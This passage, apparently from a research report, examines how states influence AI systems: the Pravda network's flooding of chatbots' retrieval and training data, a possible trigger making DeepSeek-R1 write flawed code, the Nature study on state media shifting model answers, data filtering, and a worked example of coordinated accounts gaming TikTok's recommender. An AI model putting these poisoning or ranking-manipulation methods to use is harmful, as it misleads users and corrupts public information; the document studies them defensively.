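In a November 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1, the American security company CrowdStrike came closer to finding a trigger. The model wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended this and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, which would make it a natural trojan. A state that planted such a trigger on purpose could offer the same explanation, and the flawed code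 alone would not disprove it.

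## The Pravda network and attempts to reach chatbots

A state can try to influence a chatbot's answers without a hidden trigger by publishing propaganda where the chatbot is likely to find it. Researchers think this is a main purpose of the Pravda network, a group of more than 150 websites that republish Kremlin-aligned material in over 80 languages. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites and repeat their claims, but two well-known audits found very different rates of repetition, 5% and 33%. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots that fetch web pages before they answer. Nobody has shown that the network's articles changed what a model learned in training.

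### Who runs the sites

Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administered the sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) identify TigerWeb's owner as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer who once worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government.

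The European Union imposed sanctions on Shevchenko and TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation and Molfar, a private intelligence company, found that TigerWeb was still connected to the network in 2026. This evidence identifies the company that maintains the sites, but not the officials, if any, who direct or pay for the work.

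The sites do no reporting of their own. They copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and publish it under names that suggest separate local outlets. By NewsGuard's count, about 40 sites are in Russian and target parts of Ukraine, about 70 target the rest of Europe, and about 30 target countries elsewhere, from Burkina Faso to Japan. Others cover a theme, such as NATO or Donald Trump. (Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site, is not part of the network.)

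The German broadcaster NDR analysed the Pravda network's German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. NDR found that 80% of the site's sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The site appears to have slowed down a lot, from a three-year average of over 700 articles a day to about 100 a day in June 2026.

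### Few readers and millions of articles

One of the network's English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. Yet the network published about 10,000 articles a day, or 3.6 million a year.

These figures come from NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studied the network in late 2024 and early 2025. The nonprofit also found that the sites had poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function. It concluded that their operators may have built them to flood language models with pro-Russian text, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

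The sites are easier for software to use. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, notes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the English site provides a sitemap, a directory that helps programs called crawlers find and copy its pages. This is weak evidence of a plan to reach chatbots, because ordinary news sites also provide sitemaps to appear in search results.

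Other motives could explain much of this behaviour. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how the sites help Russian outlets get around sanctions by republishing their material. Contractors may also produce millions of articles because high output impresses whoever pays them. The network began in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its operators probably weren't targeting chatbots at first, though their aims may have changed.

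Leaked files provide more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, which has worked for the Kremlin. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 of the agency's files. According to one plan for Germany, 200,000 web pages already existed, and the target was "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian passages in its most popular pages. European officials thought the files were genuine, and Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites shown in them existed. The files show that Russian operators want to influence chatbots, but not that they have succeeded.

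These projects differ from campaigns that only use AI to write. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write social media comments. Those operations were aimed at human readers and used OpenAI's product, so OpenAI could close their accounts. Someone who plants web pages for a chatbot to find doesn't need an account. A campaign can do both, and DFRLab says the Pravda network has used AI tools to produce its material.

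### Two routes into an answer

A chatbot that uses retrieval turns the question into search terms. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the language model reads some of them and writes an answer. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls manipulating those pages "RAG poisoning". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched pages.

Training takes longer because a crawler has to collect the page, the page has to pass the developer's filters, and the model has to learn from it. Months later, the claim may appear in an answer with no source, which makes it harder for the user to judge.

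Retrieval is easier to block, because a developer can blacklist the offending sites, with effect from the next search. Once a model has learned from an article, DFRLab argues, the only fix is to retrain it fully, which is very expensive. Developers can also correct particular answers with a little further training, but they first have to find the wrong ones.

Even a good blacklist may not change a chatbot's answers. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites, tested a blacklist of 191 sites on Anthropic's Claude. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim hardly differed (10 and 13), and the sample was too small to show whether the list affected agreement. The same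 stories are available from other sites, and the Pravda network keeps adding new domains.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

In an audit published on 6 March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each story in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a "malign" request meant to produce misinformation. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the story, 48% refuted it, and 18% gave no judgement. The one-third figure is the most widely quoted on this subject.

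Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
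| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each raised in three ways | 13 questions with a yes or no answer |
| An answer counts as repeating the claim if | it states the claim as fact, or adds only a warning to be cautious | it confirms the claim |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The audits differ far more in how often chatbots repeated a claim than in how often they cited the network. This suggests that the difference in repetition rates comes largely from how the researchers asked the questions and judged the answers.

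The wording of the questions probably mattered a lot. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Donald Trump's social media platform), and six repeated the false story. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited the Pravda network. NewsGuard's report does not break down the results by type of question. If chatbots had repeated false claims in 10% of answers to innocent questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malign ones, the average would still be 33%. An innocent user would then face a much smaller risk than the headline figure suggests.

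*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), measured a similar effect on citations. It tested four chatbots with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, which produced 300 answers. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

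NewsGuard's stricter coding also contributed to the gap. In the Harvard study, 20 answers cited a Pravda site but described the claim as unverified or as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all of these as misinformation would raise the study's rate from 5% to about 10%, so coding explains only part of the gap, unless many answers that did not cite Pravda contained similar warnings.

A chatbot's answer can mislead even when a warning follows the false claim. In a later test, someone asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. NewsGuard's coding would probably catch an answer like this, which a simple test of whether the chatbot said "yes" might miss.

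The audits also took place almost seven weeks apart, which gave companies time to correct the answers NewsGuard had publicised. NewsGuard tested several smaller chatbots that the Harvard study left out.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions. Their own percentages rest on only 13 questions, and repeating these many times added little new information. On three of the questions, for example, Copilot cited the Pravda network all eight times it was asked. Copilot cited the network in 27% of its answers, accounting for 28 of the study's 34 citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. Yet Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, so counting links to Pravda is a poor measure of how often chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods.

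### Data voids

The Harvard study argues that most of these citations come from *data voids*, subjects on which little reliable material exists, and not from successful manipulation. A search engine has to return something, so if only a Pravda site has written about an alleged event, the chatbot may use it. The evidence for this explanation is the type of question that led to each citation:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
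|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's false stories | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

No chatbot cited the Pravda network when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim many journalists had examined, but Copilot cited the network every time it was asked the same question about Armenia. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly reports that nearly all the leading chatbots correctly identified the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine as a Russian atrocity, because news organisations had covered it thoroughly in many languages.

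Alyukov and colleagues reason that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, chatbots would cite the network in response to all kinds of questions. This is a reasonable test of broad influence, and they found none. But the result does not rule out manipulation, because filling data voids is itself a way to manipulate a chatbot. A network that copies 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids without choosing its subjects carefully.

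A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, because reliable outlets will have no reports of it until someone notices the story and checks it. According to GDI, for example, Russian state media falsely claimed that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and mainstream outlets had not covered the claim. GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, about the capture eight times. Its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

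If the main problem is a lack of reliable material, publishing fact-checks and better local reporting will help more than blocking one network, whether or not Russia fills these voids deliberately. In that case, most people will seldom see Pravda's stories, because few ask about obscure events. The risk is greater in a crisis, when many people may ask about an alleged attack before reporters have checked it.

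### Tests of newer chatbots

The most recent broad test is fairly reassuring. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked the six most-used chatbots in the United States 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

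Chatbots also failed less often than traditional search engines, even though NPR judged the search engines leniently, counting a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

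GDI's results from October 2026 look much worse. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers, but this includes answers that named the Russian source and warned the user about it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers.

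The choice of subjects can explain much of the difference between the two tests' results. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR test, while GDI looked for data voids. Chatbots that handle well-known propaganda competently may still be unreliable on an event that only one side has reported.

Another Russian operation has tried to make one source look like many. Miller summarises a report by Demos, a British think tank, on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation linked to the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of 3,000 answers from five leading models, 16.6% served the operation's aim and another 30.9% used its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The answers cited 437 different links to its material, spread across sites that reinforced one another. A chatbot that treats agreement between websites as confirmation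 could easily repeat the mistake of the reviewers at Minab, who all relied on one database entry.

These tests don't measure how many people receive such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. It combines Google search trends, the average number of questions per visit, and survey data on the use of chatbots for news, then applies ISD's finding that 18% of answers cited Russian state-linked sources.

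That 18% is too high for ordinary use, because two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious. With the 11% rate for neutral questions, the estimate falls to about 308,000. A citation also does not mean the answer supported Russia's view, and almost none of ISD's citations led to the Pravda network. But the estimate assumes that each person who gets news from a chatbot does so only once a month, which is surely too low. The estimate is useful mainly as a rough indication of scale.

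### Forty thousand articles in a public archive

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. DFRLab searched it for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl had begun copying the site much more often, probably because its software had started to rate the domain as more important.

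Each monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion items, so 40,000 articles would be one in every 50,000 items in a release. But a model's answer about a particular village may depend more on the few pages that mention it. If 50 of the 60 pages on a subject come from Pravda, they could shape the model's answer despite being a tiny share of the whole archive.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles, because the training data for the model it used ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Such a model continues the text it receives, which makes it easier to check for memorised passages.

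DFRLab instead tried a January 2023 RT article that repeated the false claim about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, Llama reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text. This is strong evidence that the article was in Llama's training data. It does not show that a chatbot built on Llama would present the claim as true, since a model can memorise a false claim and still label it false when asked about it.

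Two other operations left much less trace. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of its articles. Meta removes duplicates and filters its data before training, so it may have discarded these pages. Alternatively, the model may have learned from them without memorising the exact words, which this test would miss.

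Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its websites failed to reach chatbots because of their design. The pages use JavaScript to load their text in the reader's browser, but Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so its copies of the pages that DFRLab checked contained none of that text. Glassbridge's press releases did not have this problem, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary almost word for word.

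DFRLab nevertheless concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data, which is fair for the RT article. It also concludes that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models, which goes beyond the evidence. The 250-document experiment it cites tested a backdoor, not propaganda.

Filtering training data is a practical defence, and DFRLab recommends it especially to smaller developers, who rely more on public archives and tend to check them less carefully. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting accounts of some subjects, so a model would learn mostly the state's version.

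## State-controlled media in the training data of language models

Chinese state media has probably made some American chatbots more favourable to China's government, at least when people question them in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in Nature in May 2026, presents six studies that support this conclusion. Unlike most of the evidence on the Pravda network, the paper concerns the text that models learn from in training. One study is an experiment in which state media changed a small model's answers, and the other five suggest that something similar has happened to widely used commercial models. Waight, Yang and colleagues think China did not intend to influence the models.

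### Official scripts in a public training collection

The first study measured how much Chinese state text reaches developers' training data. China's central authorities sometimes order newspapers to print articles that the government has written. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched for copies of this material, which they call state-coordinated media, in the roughly 189 million Chinese pages of CulturaX, a public training collection built from Common Crawl.

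Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

The threshold was 0.2, so two documents with 500 sequences each would have to share at least 100. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

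About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Between 3% and 24% of pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched, while pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The paper notes that 1.64% is 41 times the share of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web, but only the Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers counted copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was still about 12 times as common.

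Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website. Most matches were also partial, often because a page used the same official phrases as a scripted article. The study therefore measures the spread of official language across the Chinese web more than the spread of complete articles.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs that their models had memorised state-coordinated media. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the continuation could be turned into the real ending by changing less than 40% of the characters. The models completed between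 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, at least as many as from the other web pages.

A model might complete a stock phrase by guessing, which is easier when the opening has only one ending. In a sample of 9.5 million pages, that was true of 44% of the ordinary openings and 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

The researchers also tested one three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 widely printed scripted articles, and at least one model could finish 37 of them. Given the start of a report on a 2015 interest-rate cut, GPT-4 supplied the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. It must have learned those figures in training, but the source is unclear because many websites probably carried the same report. A model that has memorised a text will not necessarily repeat its opinions, and DFRLab's test of the RT article also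 left open whether a model would do so.

### Adding state media to a model's training

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's opinions. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies further, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind:

- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
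- general web pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled state-coordinated media

All three copies then received the same question-answering training, mostly in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

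After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. For example, the original model and the copy trained on general web pages both called China an autocracy. The copy trained on unscripted news called it a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

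The researchers changed only the training text, so the text must have caused these differences. Eddie Yang, one of the two lead authors, says in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* that the added documents are "doing real work". The scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled papers and covered similar subjects, so comparing them suggests that government scripting has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news.

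The size of the effect in a commercial model is less certain. The state text came last in Llama's training, and later training tends to have more influence. The effect also shrank when the question-answering examples were translated into Chinese. The 80% figure measures how many answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The main result did hold for a newer model, Llama 3.1.

The training also affected output in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in English. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should therefore be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

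### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers tested this prediction by putting 70 questions about China, such as whether its parliament was a "rubber stamp", to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer had come from the Chinese question. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

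An extended version of the test used models as judges and covered 828 questions about six countries. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 69% of the time. The figure was 88% for Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

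The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had written about Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

Few conversations are affected, since Chinese politics came up in an estimated 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations. In a sample of 98 of these, almost half of the users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30% wanted an answer. State-friendly wording may therefore spread further through text that people publish or hand in as their own.

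### Press freedom in 37 countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Sweden, that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most writing in such a language presumably comes from one country's media. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders.

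The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and some answers were less favourable in the national language.

The result does not seem to come from models being more positive in some languages regardless of subject, because they were generally not more positive about the United States or China in those languages. They did, however, show some favour towards China in languages from countries with little press freedom. The result also held with other measures of press freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, particularly for Claude.

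Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Countries such as Tajikistan and Pakistan also differ from Norway and Denmark in wealth, the amount of text online and many other factors that might affect a model's answers.

### Which results are causal

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search of CulturaX | Nothing | State text is present in public training data |
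| Memorisation | Nothing about the models' training | Commercial models have probably learned from it |
| Further training of Llama | The training text | State text makes a small model's answers more favourable |
| Chinese and English questions (two studies) | The language of the question | Language causes the difference, but the reason is uncertain |
| 37 countries | The language, but not press freedom | Favourable answers are correlated with a less free press |

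The most obvious alternative explanation is that Chinese speakers think better of their government than English speakers do, and that models learn this from ordinary people's writing. The Llama experiment provides some support for this, since even general Chinese web pages made the answers somewhat more favourable. But ordinary opinion does not explain why scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news. The two explanations also overlap, because Chinese censors remove criticism from the web and the remaining writing is a poor guide to what people think.

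A side study of childhood vaccines largely avoids confusing the influence of official text with that of public opinion. Each country has an official schedule of ages for vaccine doses. Researchers asked three models for these ages in the languages of 59 countries and examined the doses for which a country's schedule differs from the American one. GPT-4o gave the local age about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for a country with 98%. This suggests that official text can influence answers in a language that one country dominates, whatever its speakers think of the government. The influence was limited, though, because the models most often gave the American age.

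Other explanations remain possible. A company's later training may work differently in Chinese, or a chatbot trained to please its users may give Chinese speakers the answers they tend to prefer. Training two copies of a large commercial model, one with state media and one without, would resolve much of this uncertainty but would be extremely expensive. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. Their argument is fairly strong for China, where they have an experiment and direct evidence from training data, and weaker for the other countries, where they have only the correlation.

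### Newer models

The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so three of the studies were repeated on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a test of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, in 38 countries. Newer models tend to be more favourable to China in Chinese than older ones, so general progress in AI has not removed the difference.

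Chinese models favour the Chinese government more than foreign models do. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. In a later comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. Control over a developer therefore seems to affect a model more than control over the press does, but China does not control OpenAI or Anthropic.

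A company could hide the difference between a model's answers in different languages by translating every question into English before the model answers. Waight and colleagues point out that the text from state-controlled media would still be in the training data.

### Influence without an attack

The Russian contractors in the leaked files set targets for "training" AI platforms, but the Chinese newspapers in the Nature paper wrote for Chinese readers. The newspapers' articles reached foreign models because crawlers copy whatever is freely available. Waight and colleagues compare the effect to data poisoning but say it does not require intent.

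Authoritarian governments have several advantages in shaping what language models learn, even when they aren't trying to influence AI. Their newspapers repeat the same phrases, which makes the phrases easier for a model to learn, and their censors remove competing accounts. State outlets are publicly funded and often free to read, while many independent newspapers rely on paywalls. Some of these newspapers, including The New York Times, are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment.

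The main concern is that governments now have a reason to use state-controlled media to influence language models deliberately. A state that already pays for thousands of articles could publish more in languages where models have little other text to learn from. Other countries would find it hard to respond, because publishing a newspaper involves no hacking or fake accounts, and it would be hard to prove that the newspaper was meant mainly for web crawlers.

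Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, writes that investments in state-run media "are paying dividends in the age of AI". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the studies measured what models write but not whether it changed readers' minds.

### State media from 136 countries

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues published a much broader survey of training data, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched two public collections, one in English and one in other languages, for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without duplicates. They used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of state media, to separate independent public broadcasters such as the BBC from state-controlled outlets.

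State media makes up a large share of the text in some smaller languages. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| Language | Pages from any state media | Pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

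The share from any state media was only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because there is so much other text in those languages. The Chinese figure is not directly comparable with the 1.64% in the Nature paper, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for copied text on any site.

In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the figures gives:

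controlled outlets: 0.14% of all pages in 2013, 0.18% in 2025

independent outlets: 0.22% of all pages in 2013, 0.01% in 2025

State-controlled outlets published more from 2016, but the sharp rise in their share of training data after mid-2024 came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers. When broadcasters withhold their work from AI companies, more of the remaining data comes from governments willing to provide theirs for free.

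The ratings are also debatable because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. The trend is similar with the 2022 ratings, with the share rising from 33% to 82%.

### Retrieving one side of a border dispute

State media can also influence answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each territory belonged to. The researchers varied the articles that the models received, so the experiment supports a causal claim.

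Giving a model one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. Answers differed most between languages when the model received only English articles from the country whose language the question was in. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent but did not increase their agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2, whereas retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8.

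Real chatbots search a much wider range of sources, so these results probably overstate the everyday risk. But one side of a dispute can supply far more articles than the other. In the survey's comparison of Russia and Ukraine, state-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 articles in English and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. The Russian articles say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian articles say that Russia annexed it.

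### Filtering out Russian state media

Developers can remove state media from the training data before they train a model. The Latvian company Tilde did this with the Pravda network and other banned sites for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the blacklists included sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, but the remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. The developers used software to sort this text into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

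The topic filter was necessary because a blacklist of websites misses copies of their articles on other sites. In the Chinese collection, removing every known government and news website would have left 88% of the pages that matched state-coordinated media. But a topic filter selects pages by subject, regardless of viewpoint, so Tilde probably deleted Russian journalists' criticism of the war along with Kremlin articles about it. The five benchmarks in the paper cover grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they do not show whether the filtering changed the model's answers about Russia.

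Filtering propaganda out of training data also requires deciding what counts as propaganda. Waight and colleagues avoid the word because people use it to discredit media they oppose. In 2025, State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. A developer who removed every outlet it rates as controlled would now exclude Voice of America, along with Qatar's Al Jazeera and the state media of Singapore and South Africa. A Russian developer could also use Tilde's method to remove Western accounts of the war.

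Tilde's blacklists at least rest on public decisions by regulators, which people can examine and challenge. The developers chose the topics themselves, but they described their choice in their paper, and other companies could do the same. Publishing such rules lets outsiders see what was left out of a model's training data, though it does not make the rules neutral.

Filtering also does more harm in small languages. Removing controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur text, which may make a model worse at writing the language. Developers could instead pay independent broadcasters to let crawlers access their sites again. That would reduce state media's share of the training data without anyone having to label outlets as propaganda, but it would help little in languages with almost no independent press.

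## TikTok's recommender and Romania's annulled election

Unlike a chatbot, a recommender can show people propaganda without their asking it anything. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent with pro-Russian views, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a coordinated campaign promoted him on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election 12 days later. The public evidence of coordination and undisclosed payments is good, but the evidence that Russia directed the campaign is much weaker. Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed.

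### How a recommender ranks a video

For each video it might show, TikTok's recommender predicts how likely a particular user is to like it or comment on it, and how long they will watch. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects how much the company values that reaction, adds the results, and puts the videos with the highest scores in the user's "For You" feed. An internal document that The New York Times described in 2021 gave a simplified formula:

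score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(watch time) × V(watch time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E a predicted amount and V a weight. TikTok does not publish its current weights, but the European Commission thinks watch time matters a great deal. In preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 on TikTok and mental health, it said pressing "Not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the recommender prioritises watch time over the user's stated wishes (reported in Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026)). TikTok called the Commission's account fundamentally inaccurate.

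A new video has no record, so a recommender typically shows it to a small audience first and uses their responses to improve its predictions. Coordinated accounts can exploit this stage. Suppose that a like is worth 1 point, a comment 5 points and each second of viewing 0.02 points, and that a video needs 0.40 points to reach a wider audience. (A real recommender makes a separate prediction for each user, but averages are enough to show the effect.) A campaign video goes to 400 ordinary users, of whom 4% like it and 1% comment, and they watch for 8 seconds on average:

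score = 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.25

The video would normally go no further. But 100 members of a chat group have agreed to find it, watch all 30 seconds, like it and leave a comment.

| Who has seen the video | Likes | Comments | Average watch time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ordinary users | 4% | 1% | 8 seconds | 0.25 |
| The same users and 100 coordinated accounts | 23.2% | 20.8% | 12.4 seconds | 1.52 |
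| 10,000 more ordinary users, who respond like the first 400 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 8.2 seconds | 0.31 |
| 10,000 more ordinary users, of whom 5% comment | 4.9% | 5.8% | 8.2 seconds | 0.50 |

The 100 accounts get the video shown to 10,000 people, but they cannot keep it spreading by themselves. If the new viewers find it as dull as the first ones did, its score falls below 0.40 again. The video keeps spreading if the planted comments start an argument and one viewer in 20 joins in, because angry replies raise the score as much as friendly ones.

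TikTok's developers built the recommender to treat early enthusiasm for a video as a sign that other people will be interested, which usually works. But a like from a coordinated account looks the same as a like from a fan, so besides judging the video, the platform has to work out who is behind the accounts.

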